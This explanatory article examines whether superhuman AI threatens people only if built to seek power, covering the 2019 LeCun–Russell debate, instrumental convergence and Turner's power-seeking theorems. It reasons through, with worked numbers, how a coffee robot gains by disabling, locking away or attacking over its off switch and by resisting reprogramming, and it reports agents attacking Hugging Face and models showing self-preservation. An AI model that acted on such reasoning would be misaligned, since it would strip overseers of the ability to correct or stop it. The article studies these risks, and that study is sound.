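# Is superhuman AI dangerous only if it is built to seek power, and could it be switched off?

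## The claim that AI is dangerous only if built to seek power

Superhuman AI means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at most kinds of intellectual work. Alan Turing was already talking about machines taking control in 1951, as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell recalled in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. One common answer to this worry is that a machine has no ambitions unless somebody gives it some, and that people could in any case switch off or destroy a machine that misbehaved. Other researchers think a capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep people from stopping it, even if nobody gave it ambitions.

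A short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador is one of the plainest statements of the view that AI is dangerous only if it is built to seek power. It started an argument on Facebook with Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. That argument contained most of the later dispute in outline. Readers need a few terms to follow it.

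### Agents, goals and training

An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach an objective. An example is a program that books a trip on request by searching for flights, filling in the forms and trying another card if a payment fails. A program that answers one question and stops is hardly an agent.

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with something else. For example, a student who wants to become a doctor may spend a summer studying organic chemistry without caring about the subject.

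*Power seeking* is gaining or keeping resources, influence or options, including the option to keep running. This is broader than the everyday meaning, and it includes a program that copies itself to a second server so that a crash won't interrupt its work. *Shutdown resistance* is acting to prevent or delay being stopped, or ignoring an instruction to stop, whatever the reason.

Most of the agents now in dispute run on language models, and how developers make these models affects what "built to seek power" can mean. In the first stage, a training program feeds the model huge amounts of text and has it predict each next word. After each prediction, the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. In the second stage, developers train the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model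 produces an attempt, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the *reward*, and the adjustments make behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Developers choose the text, tasks and rewards, but they don't write a final goal into the system's code, and they find out how the model behaves only after training it.

### The essay's argument

LeCun, then at Facebook, and Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. Its reasoning runs in four steps.

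1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and does not supply the goal.
2. In animals the goals came from natural selection, which wired survival into even the simplest nervous systems as instinct. Among our primate ancestors intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others, so people now tend to run intelligence and the urge to dominate together.
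3. AI systems did not pass through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. An AI system's intelligence will therefore serve whatever goals people set for it, and it will have no wish to take over.

LeCun and Zador support the second step by comparing animal species. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, and orangutans, which are also very intelligent, live mostly alone. When males of these species fight, they fight over females. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance seeking is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. They take other risks seriously, including AI weapons, economic disruption and failures in life-critical applications, but write that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command".

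Both sides accept the first step, that intelligence can serve any goal. Bengio made the same point in a November 2026 interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, but concluded that intelligence can therefore serve terrible goals, whether they belong to a human or to the AI itself. The argument is weakest between the third step and the fourth. Natural selection is one way for a system to end up protecting itself, and LeCun and Zador do not ask whether there are others. (Some critics also reject the third step, because they think training is itself a kind of selection.) A system with no survival instinct might still protect itself because another of its goals requires it, just as the student learns chemistry for the sake of another goal.

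### The exchange of 2019

Elliot Olds raised this objection almost immediately in a comment on LeCun's post, in a thread preserved in full as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Olds wrote that a generally intelligent AI given the goal of making as much money as possible in the stock market will resist shutdown, because being shut down would stop it from making money. He added that it will also try to become more powerful, because power would help it make more. Russell supported him with a small mathematical example in which a coffee-fetching robot's best move is to disable the human who might switch it off. Bengio then asked LeCun what he thought of it.

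LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it applied only in "a fantasy world" where engineers were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine yet foolish enough to give it a moronic objective with no safeguards. He said that cars without brakes would kill people too, but that no one would have a reason to leave out the brakes. He also held that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones.

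The essay was about whether a machine would have any motive to resist, but LeCun was now defending the view that competent designers would foresee the motive and block it. The participants carried on as if the subject had not changed. This second view depends on how good people are at writing objectives, which the thread discussed next. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines out of line with human values. Richard Mallah answered that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that there is money in releasing AI before it is safe enough. Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." His main example was social media software that maximised clicks.

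LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell took this as an admission that the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and had changed it only after the damage showed. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since societies always correct bad incentives when side effects emerge. Both readings fit the facts, because people gave a powerful system the wrong objective by accident and fixed it afterwards. But we can't tell from this episode whether they could have fixed it if the system had been capable enough to get in their way.

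In the thread, LeCun accepted that there would be mistakes, as there were with early jetliners, but wrote that "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell countered with climate change. He argued that nobody designed the corporation to endanger humanity, yet fossil-fuel companies pursuing a fixed objective, profit, foresaw global warming five decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. If climate change counts as an existential threat (Russell said only that many people argue it is at least close to one), LeCun's sentence is false. It could still be true that AI in particular won't produce such a threat by accident, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while legislators can't do the same to a company. LeCun had made that argument himself, and Bengio granted that it had force.

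Bengio mediated much of the thread. He thought the debate depended on whether people can handle the gap between the objective they give a machine and what they actually want. He was not sure they could, but found it reasonable to think that one day they would. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. He also raised two worries that neither side had dwelt on. A single foolish or greedy person might release a dangerous system on purpose, and as systems gain power, mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react.

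Near the end, LeCun listed the points he thought were agreed. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, people must change them when bad effects appear, and there should be an easy way to do so by training. He thought the remaining disagreement was over the risk of accidentally producing a powerful system whose objective was bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". That describes the central disagreement fairly, but Russell's side would challenge the word "somehow", because a system that gains by keeping its present objective has a reason to stop people from editing it.

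LeCun also remarked that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. Systems learned in advance and then applied what they had learned, but they could not invent new strategies in the real world. In 2019 this was a good reason to call the whole discussion premature, but it no longer is.

### The source of danger and the remedy

Two claims run through the thread, and people who hold one usually assert the other in the same breath.

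The **source claim** is that an AI system threatens people only if somebody builds a drive for power or survival into it. The **remedy claim** is that if an AI system turns out badly, people can switch it off or destroy it.

Either claim could be true without the other. If the source claim is right and ordinary goals never lead to resistance, a government or a criminal group could still build a system to seize power and spread copies of it over data centres in a dozen countries. The danger would then come from the source LeCun named, but the off switch might still fail. If the source claim is wrong and Olds's trading program does try to block its own shutdown, an operator can still stop it by pulling the plug, as long as it runs on one computer in a locked room and controls nothing outside it.

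The two claims also need different evidence. The claim that AI is dangerous only if built to seek power is about goals and how training shapes them. The claim that it could be switched off is about hardware, copies, how much people depend on the system, how capable it is compared with those trying to stop it, and how soon they notice. A catastrophe that nobody intended can happen only if both claims are false. If someone intends a catastrophe, the first claim offers no protection, and preventing it depends entirely on being able to switch the system off.

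LeCun defended both claims in 2019, starting with the need for sensible objectives. If those somehow failed, he had a list of "escalating solutions", which included physically attacking the machine and building a second AI to neutralise it. The essay separates the two claims less clearly. Its argument is only about where the danger comes from, but it ends with a line about robots remaining under our command, which is a claim about how to deal with the danger.

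### Where the parties stand in late 2026

LeCun has since left Meta, Facebook's parent company, and founded AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems that predict how a physical environment will change in response to an action. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, reports that he is still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the body of the article, "zero concerns" refers instead to the recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He called these incidents "totally preventable" and blamed human oversight and bad system design. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes (closed-off environments for testing software) were leaky.

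This defence differs from the one in the essay. If LeCun's description is right, the agents attacked an outside company while carrying out a task, although nobody had given them a drive for power. That would be a strong example of Russell's point about harm without malice. LeCun can answer that a break-in is far from an existential threat, and that his 2019 sentence was only about existential threats. But his case now rests mainly on engineering rather than motive, which is awkward given his earlier views. He attributes the attack to a badly made sandbox, yet three years earlier, Fortune (2023) reported, he was confident that people are "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes.

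LeCun repeated the engineering point in Seoul on 12 October. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese report of the event, he said that the agent incidents had mainly exposed defects in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risk. 박 (2026), a Korean reporter, writes in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he called AI takeover science fiction. He said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also argued that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system will appear overnight.

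This view draws on LeCun's low opinion of language models. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he argued that they do well where sequences are predictable, as in code and mathematics, but badly in the physical world, where no robot yet matches a ten-year-old. He had called the bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" at Brown University in April (Brown University, 2026). If he is right, the danger is further off than his opponents believe, but that doesn't rule it out. In Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026), an account of a lecture he gave in Paris in September, he accepts that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge, though not in the next three years. The article ends by observing that, by his own reasoning, the systems to worry about would be the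 world models he means to build.

His opponents now take a harder line. Bengio, who cautiously mediated in 2019, says that humanity is "losing control" of the technology and names autonomous agents as the central threat, in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems. Russell rejects the claim that dangerous AI could be switched off. Asked whether AI systems would go along with an attempt to take them offline, he answered "No, probably not", in Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. In 2019 he argued that no survival instinct was necessary for AI to be dangerous. In November 2026, in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he said that today's systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct", known from observation and to some extent from measurement. His earlier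 claim was a mathematical one about any system with a fixed objective, whereas the newer one describes how existing models behave and so depends on experimental evidence.

Even Meta, LeCun's former employer, has shifted its position. Alexandr Wang, who leads its superintelligence work, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*.

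### What other experts believe

Those opinions come from a few famous people, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of a wider group. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or work experience in machine learning, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field defined the subject as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is close to superhuman AI.

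Four of the statements bear directly on LeCun's case:

| Statement | Agree | Mean (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.06 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.39 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.76 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.13 |

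The first two rows concern the source claim, and the third is the remedy claim almost word for word. Neither claim has majority support in this sample. Field found that the answers fall into two clusters. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can turn it off, and that others exaggerate the risk. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect drives for self-preservation and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. People who accept the source claim therefore tend to accept the remedy claim too, though neither logically requires the other. These are correlations, however, and some are modest. Industry respondents also leaned, on average, towards agreeing with two conflicting statements, that AIs will have no drives and that drives for self-preservation will emerge.

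The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share of respondents who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, serve most final goals. But in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The percentages for respondents' occupations correspond to whole numbers of people if 86 answered that question, and the averages for AI safety researchers are consistent with a group of seven. The safety researchers' near-unanimous rejection of the off switch (a mean of 1.29) is therefore the view of very few people, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

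Field suspects that sceptics are more often unfamiliar with the safety literature than opposed to it. Among respondents who knew the idea of scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who think a risk is far-fetched have little reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and none changed opinion by a statistically significant amount. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, though a five-minute excerpt is a weak test.

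A team at University College London surveyed a far larger sample, asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threat was not their main worry. But people answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so a researcher who names misinformation may also believe that a superhuman system would resist shutdown. When Field asked his respondents directly whether drives for self-preservation would emerge, they were evenly split.

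## How an ordinary goal gives a reason to avoid being switched off

The argument that Olds and Russell put to LeCun was more than ten years old by then. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) had made it using the example of a seemingly harmless robot that only plays chess. He wrote that, without special precautions, this robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

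A robot whose only goal is to play chess can't play while it is switched off, so it will choose actions that make being switched off less likely. If one person keeps trying to unplug it, the robot does better by killing that person, because a simple chess objective contains nothing that counts against murder, as Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily explains this to friends, while people at some of his lectures have stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

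The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the general thesis of instrumental convergence, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He claims only that if an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then under a fairly wide range of conditions the agent will care about its own survival "instrumentally to some degree", even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

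Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word for these tendencies, "drives", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most adults file a tax return without having a drive to do it. They file because not filing would get in the way of many other things they want. LeCun's case rests largely on machines having no urges, but a machine could likewise have a reason to avoid being switched off without having an urge to.

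In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguish two versions of the thesis. The weak version is that an AI system of ordinary design could end up protecting itself in this way, and they regard that as nearly certain. The strong version is that such a system very likely would, and they think this needs several further assumptions.

Russell (2017) used fetching coffee as his example instead of chess. His slide says "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" below Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell concluded that Turing was wrong to rely on the switch, because a superintelligent machine would take steps to disable it.

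### The coffee robot in numbers

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell said it was trivial to build a toy Markov decision process in which an ordinary goal gives a robot a reason to avoid being switched off. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of choice in which each action leads, with known probabilities, from one state to another and earns reward. In Russell's example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human has some chance, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot has no built-in hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

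He gave no numbers, but a version with numbers is easy to build, and it allows a check on LeCun's replies. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each cup it delivers. Before each cup there is a 5% chance that someone switches it off for good, after which it earns nothing. Before it starts, the robot can disable the switch, which costs nothing and removes the risk. (This is milder than Russell's button, but the logic is the same.)

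For a job of one cup, the expected reward is 0.95 with the switch working and 1 with it disabled, so disabling the switch gains 0.05. For a job of 100 cups, the robot delivers the first cup with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.95², because it has to get through two chances of shutdown. Continuing this pattern and adding up all 100 probabilities gives an expected total of about 18.9 cups, compared with 100 if the switch is disabled.

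| Cups in the job | Expected cups, switch working | Expected cups, switch disabled | Gain from disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 18.9 | 100 | 81.1 |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 1,000 | 981.0 |

If the switch is left working, the expected number of cups completed in a job of n cups is 19 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), which never exceeds 19 however long the job is. After about the first fifty cups, each extra cup ordered adds almost one full cup to what the robot can expect to gain by disabling the switch.

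Russell's "however small" is also right. If the chance of shutdown before each cup is only 0.1%, a robot with a working switch can expect 95.1 of its 100 cups, so disabling the switch still gains almost 5. If disabling it has no downside, the robot has a reason to do so unless the chance of shutdown is exactly zero. If there is a downside, the size of the job matters. Suppose disabling the switch meant losing the value of one cup. At the original 5% chance of shutdown before each cup, the one-cup robot would leave the switch alone, but the 100-cup robot would still disable it.

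In the coffee example, the strength of the instrumental goal depends on the job. It is worth 0.05 in one and 81.1 in another, and all of that value comes from the coffee. LeCun said that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, and his evidence was again the orangutan, which does not try to dominate others. But if an orangutan would gain little by dominating its neighbours, we can't infer from its behaviour how strong an instrumental goal can be when there is a lot to gain.

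### LeCun's first three replies

LeCun's first point in his reply to Russell was that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. In the model, he is right about the motive, because the robot gains nothing from a disabled switch after the last cup. But the robot disabled the switch before it started. It has no reason to stop anyone from repairing the switch afterwards, but a repair is least useful then. People usually want to stop a machine in the middle of a job, because of something it is doing, and the motive is still there at that point. A working switch reduces the number of cups the robot can expect to deliver by 32.5 when 50 remain, and by 2.4 when 10 remain.

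Many jobs also have no end point, such as Olds's example of a program told to make as much money as possible. Even a job with a clear end may leave an agent with a reason to keep going, as Bostrom argues in a footnote about an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. The coffee robot could do the same if its reward depended on the coffee really having arrived, and it has to be running to check. But this is a weak motive. A robot that is 99.9% sure it delivered the coffee can gain at most 0.001 of its reward by checking, so it will stop if checking carries a larger penalty. Bostrom's own argument requires that the extra checks have no relevant downside. LeCun's reply therefore works reasonably well for short jobs with a definite end and some penalty for effort.

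LeCun then said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes an earlier post in which LeCun already used his comparison with a car without brakes.

The simplest safeguard term is a penalty for disabling the switch, but larger jobs need larger penalties. Anything above 0.05 is enough for one cup of coffee, while 100 cups require a penalty above about 81. A penalty of 1, equal to the value of one cup and twenty times what the one-cup job requires, deters the robot in jobs of up to six cups but fails for larger ones.

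LeCun could answer that any sensible designer would make the penalty enormous. If it is a million, the robot will leave the switch alone in any job of fewer than a million cups. But the penalty may not cover every way of preventing shutdown. Suppose the switch is in a cupboard that the robot can lock. The switch would still work, but nobody could reach it, so the robot would deliver all 100 cups without incurring the penalty, however large it was. Even a lock that only halved the chance of shutdown, to 2.5% before each cup, would raise the expected number of cups delivered from 18.9 to 35.9.

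Russell, quoted by Muehlhauser, makes this point more generally. A system that optimises an objective covering only some of the variables in a situation will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a March 2008 lecture, expected a similar problem with rules against self-improvement. If designers gave a system an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second program to run the changed version. Russell compares writing such restrictions to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent.

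This depends on how many things the system can do. If a machine has only five possible actions, its designer can list them all and penalize the bad ones, but nobody can list everything an agent could do by writing programs, sending messages and spending money.

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a post from a month after the thread, gives a better defence of LeCun than he gave himself. It contrasts a wheeled machine with a fixed coffee routine, which is no great danger to anyone, with a general servant that can act on any request. The servant has to work out whose coffee to fetch and how much, and that neither frozen coffee nor a downloaded picture of a cup will do. If it can get all that right, it would be odd for it to count the errand as a success when somebody dies on the way. Perhaps anything able to understand such requests already has some of the safeguards, without anyone adding them separately.

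Commenters under the post objected that this understanding serves whatever objective the servant has. A system that optimises for satisfied requests may understand coffee perfectly and still do terrible things to create a supply of easy requests. The post makes the literal-minded genie a less plausible picture of advanced AI, but it doesn't settle whether such an AI would disable its off switch. A robot can understand that people want a working switch without giving that wish any weight, and it would still stand to gain 81.1 cups by disabling the switch.

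Third, LeCun said that designers would have to be rather incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms to the objective when bad behaviour shows up. The coffee model covers this case if the 5% chance of shutdown before each cup is replaced by a 5% chance that the owner reprograms the robot to make tea, which is worth nothing under its current objective. The expected number of cups of coffee is then 18.9 if the owner can reprogram the robot and 100 if the robot prevents this. A robot with a fixed goal therefore has the same reason to prevent reprogramming as it has to prevent shutdown.

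Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity and thinks it is in a sense more basic than survival. Software can move to another body or leave copies behind, but a copy with different goals wouldn't pursue the original ones. Gallow later found some support for Bostrom in *Instrumental Divergence*, where his decision-theoretic analysis shows a bias towards preserving one's desires, even if they are chosen at random. But an agent might change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. The tea calculation also assumes that the robot judges the future by its current objective. If it cared only about earning reward, whatever the reward was for, it would lose nothing by being reprogrammed to earn 1 per cup of tea.

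Bengio accepted LeCun's point that engineers can change a machine's objective directly, but thought that future systems might be clever enough to foil such attempts. LeCun answered that people could then build similarly powerful AI systems to set the objectives. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one program generates output such as images and the discriminator learns to tell it from real examples. Bengio was not convinced. He said that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing a single kind of output. He regarded this as a research problem that might well be solvable. Until someone solves it, revising objectives is a good safeguard against faults that people notice before the system can block the revision, but a doubtful one after that.

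### Would the robot attack anyone?

In a Vanity Fair interview that LeCun quoted in the thread, Russell had said that a coffee robot would kill a person who threatened it, because "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". Zador questioned whether killing was the optimal solution. Unless the robot is omnipotent, he argued, killing people is risky, since they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy.

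The model can include this if the robot is given the option to attack. A successful attack removes the danger of shutdown, but if the attack fails, people destroy the robot before it delivers anything. If the robot has one cup to deliver, attacking is better than leaving people alone only if the chance of failure is below 5%. Russell's claim in the interview is therefore too strong, since countering a small risk can create a larger one. With 100 cups to deliver, however, attacking is better than leaving people alone even if it fails four times out of five.

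Zador has a point here, because the robot can usually do something other than attack or do nothing. If it can lock the cupboard instead, with a 10% chance that people find out and destroy it, it can expect 90 cups, which is better than any attack that fails more than one time in ten. In most settings, some quiet method will work better than violence. But such methods still leave people without a switch they can use, as does Zador's force field.

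Russell made this point in his answer, after a sarcastic remark about two and two making four. He had claimed only that switching off the human is optimal in the decision process he had defined, and a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador replied that 642 and −638 also add up to 4, but are hardly the natural solution. By this stage the two men were answering different questions. Russell's toy example does show what he wanted it to show, that a robot can have a motive to resist without having emotions. Zador wanted to know what a robot with that motive would actually do, which depends on its other options.

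Some people on Russell's side had already considered Zador's question. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI system has less motive for conflict if it might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so, and that much depends on how well it expects to do by cooperating. In the coffee example, people could improve the robot's prospects by cutting the chance of shutdown from 5% to 0.1%. Leaving them alone would then be worth 95.1 cups, and an attack would make sense only if its chance of failure was below 4.9%. Bostrom also accepts that other powerful agents complicate his thesis in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

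### How much depends on the task environment

Alexander Turner was looking for a proof of instrumental convergence when the thread appeared, and he later published theorems on the subject. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* he writes that he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but he found the whole exchange so confused that he wouldn't use it to introduce anyone to the topic. He thinks the participants should have specified a task environment and stated their beliefs about what objective the agent might have. They could then have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it.

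A task environment consists of the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it and what each action leads to. The coffee robot example shows how much the environment matters. In every row below, the job is 100 cups, the robot's only goal is coffee, and disabling the switch takes no time or resources.

| Environment | Expected cups if the robot leaves the switch alone | Gain from disabling it |
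|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of permanent shutdown before each cup | 18.9 | 81.1 |
| 5% chance before each cup, but the robot misses only that cup | 95 | 5 |
| 0.1% chance of permanent shutdown before each cup | 95.1 | 4.9 |
| An identical robot takes over at once after any shutdown | 100 | 0 |
| People use the switch only on robots that tamper with it | 100 | 0 |

The robot's goal is the same in every row, but its motive to tamper with the switch ranges from very strong to none. The fourth row assumes that the robot values coffee whoever delivers it. In the last two rows, even the slightest drawback to tampering would make leaving the switch alone the better choice.

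Russell wrote in the thread that nobody could address his point because it was "a simple mathematical observation". That is true of the environment he described. LeCun and Zador could have pressed him on the factual question of whether a real kitchen or data centre is more like the first row or the fourth. People often shut a system down because they don't want the work to continue in its present form, so the fourth row is probably a better description of routine maintenance than of an emergency.

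Turner also finds one good point in the *Scientific American* essay, that people choose the objective and so need not choose one that rewards power seeking. In a note he later added to the review, he says he now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as specifying a system's goal, as both sides had done. On his account, reward determines how strongly each piece of training experience changes the system, and the resulting system need not pursue reward at all. If so, rewarding a robot for coffee in training doesn't guarantee that it will choose its actions by how many cups it expects them to produce.

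### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to systems that plan. Disabling the switch brings reward only through later cups, so a system that always takes the action with the greatest immediate reward has no reason to do it. Omohundro expected advanced systems to become consistent planners because inconsistency wastes resources. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, you will drive round in circles and waste your fuel. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh doubt that this pressure is very strong. People have inconsistent preferences and lose a little money on extended warranties, but they don't lose it repeatedly. An agent might decide that becoming a strict maximiser was dangerous, because it could lose values it had failed to include in its objective. These doubts count against the claim that systems will very likely turn into maximisers, but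 they offer little reassurance if developers deliberately build planning systems because planning is useful.

The system's goal must also depend on what happens after it would have been switched off. If the robot with 100 cups to deliver values each cup half as much as the one before, disabling the switch gains it only 0.19, compared with 81.1 when all cups count equally. A system with a short enough horizon has almost no reason to avoid being switched off, but it will also be bad at any job that takes months.

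Finally, the system must give too little weight to what people want. If the robot's objective values people's wish to have a switch they can use at more than 81.1 cups, the robot will leave the switch alone. It will also leave the cupboard unlocked, because the wish covers every way of defeating the switch, whereas a penalty covers only one particular action. The weight needed depends on the stakes, so a weight that is ample for 100 cups would be far too small for 1,000. Russell therefore proposes a robot that is uncertain about what people want and treats a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it is about to do something they would object to.

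## How far the theorems on power seeking reach

The coffee robot has a reason to disable its switch, but a robot whose goal was to be off by noon would have a reason to keep the switch working. The disputed claim is about a capable system pursuing almost any goal, so supporting it means comparing many goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this for Markov decision processes. It cites LeCun and Zador's essay for the rival view that people fear ambitious machines because they imagine machines as human. The paper argues instead that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment.

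### Most shufflings favour staying on

Turner and colleagues describe an environment by its states, the actions available in each state and where each action leads, without specifying rewards. A reward function then gives every state a number. There are infinitely many reward functions, so they compare each one only with its own shufflings, which assign the same numbers to different states. One action beats another for "most" reward functions if, whatever numbers you start with, it is better in at least as many shufflings as the other is.

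Suppose an agent can either shut itself down for good or carry on and settle permanently into one of three outcomes, A, B or C. It doesn't discount the future, so only the final outcome matters. The rewards 10, 5, 3 and 0 can be assigned to shutdown, A, B and C in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these and A, B or C gets it in the other 18, so the agent shuts itself down in a quarter of the cases.

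The proof starts with any arrangement in which shutdown has the highest reward and swaps that reward with A's, B's or C's. Each swap produces a different arrangement in which the agent carries on, so there are three of these for every one that favours shutdown. The result is the same if the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, since each outcome is equally likely to get the highest draw. With N lasting outcomes besides shutdown, shutdown is best one time in N + 1, which is 10% of the time with nine outcomes and 1% with 99. The agent usually stays on because it has to do so to reach the outcome with the highest reward, not because it is rewarded for surviving.

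The general result covers more than shutdown. If an agent maximises its average reward over an endless future and can settle in several different states, it tends not to settle in any particular one of them, whether that is being off or standing in the exact centre of a room. A robot can still pass through the centre of a room, but it can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

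The one-in-four figure depends on the agent's patience and on how finely the modeller divides up the future. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward for being off with the reward for the first state it would reach by carrying on. If those rewards are drawn independently, it prefers shutdown half the time. If outcome C is split into ten distinct outcomes, N rises from 3 to 12, and shutdown is best 7.7% of the time instead of 25%. None of these percentages is the probability that a real machine would resist shutdown.

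Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the best reward an agent can expect, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being switched off scores 1/2 and a choice of three lasting outcomes scores 3/4. They give an example in which seeking power is usually a mistake. One route keeps three outcomes open, and a more direct route leads to only two of them. The first route gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the better choice for only a third of reward functions. An agent that prefers either of the two outcomes on the direct route does better to take that route.

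"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cautions that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random.

### Agents that fall short of the optimum

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. Any decision procedure has a setting that can be adjusted, such as its utility function or the reward that developers use in training. A procedure is retargetable from death to survival if every setting that leads it to die can be rearranged into one that makes it survive. If each setting that leads to death can be rearranged into n settings of its own that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

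The video game Pac-Man illustrates the theorems. The player can run into a nearby ghost and die at once, or escape and end up with a cherry or an apple. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a player who maximises utility runs into the ghost. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes him escape. He escapes under four of the six ways to assign the three numbers.

Turner and Tadepalli then look at procedures that don't maximise anything. One picks an ending at random and survives two times in three. Another has a setting from 1 to 6 and dies only when the setting is 1, so it survives under five of the six settings. A procedure that always picks the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

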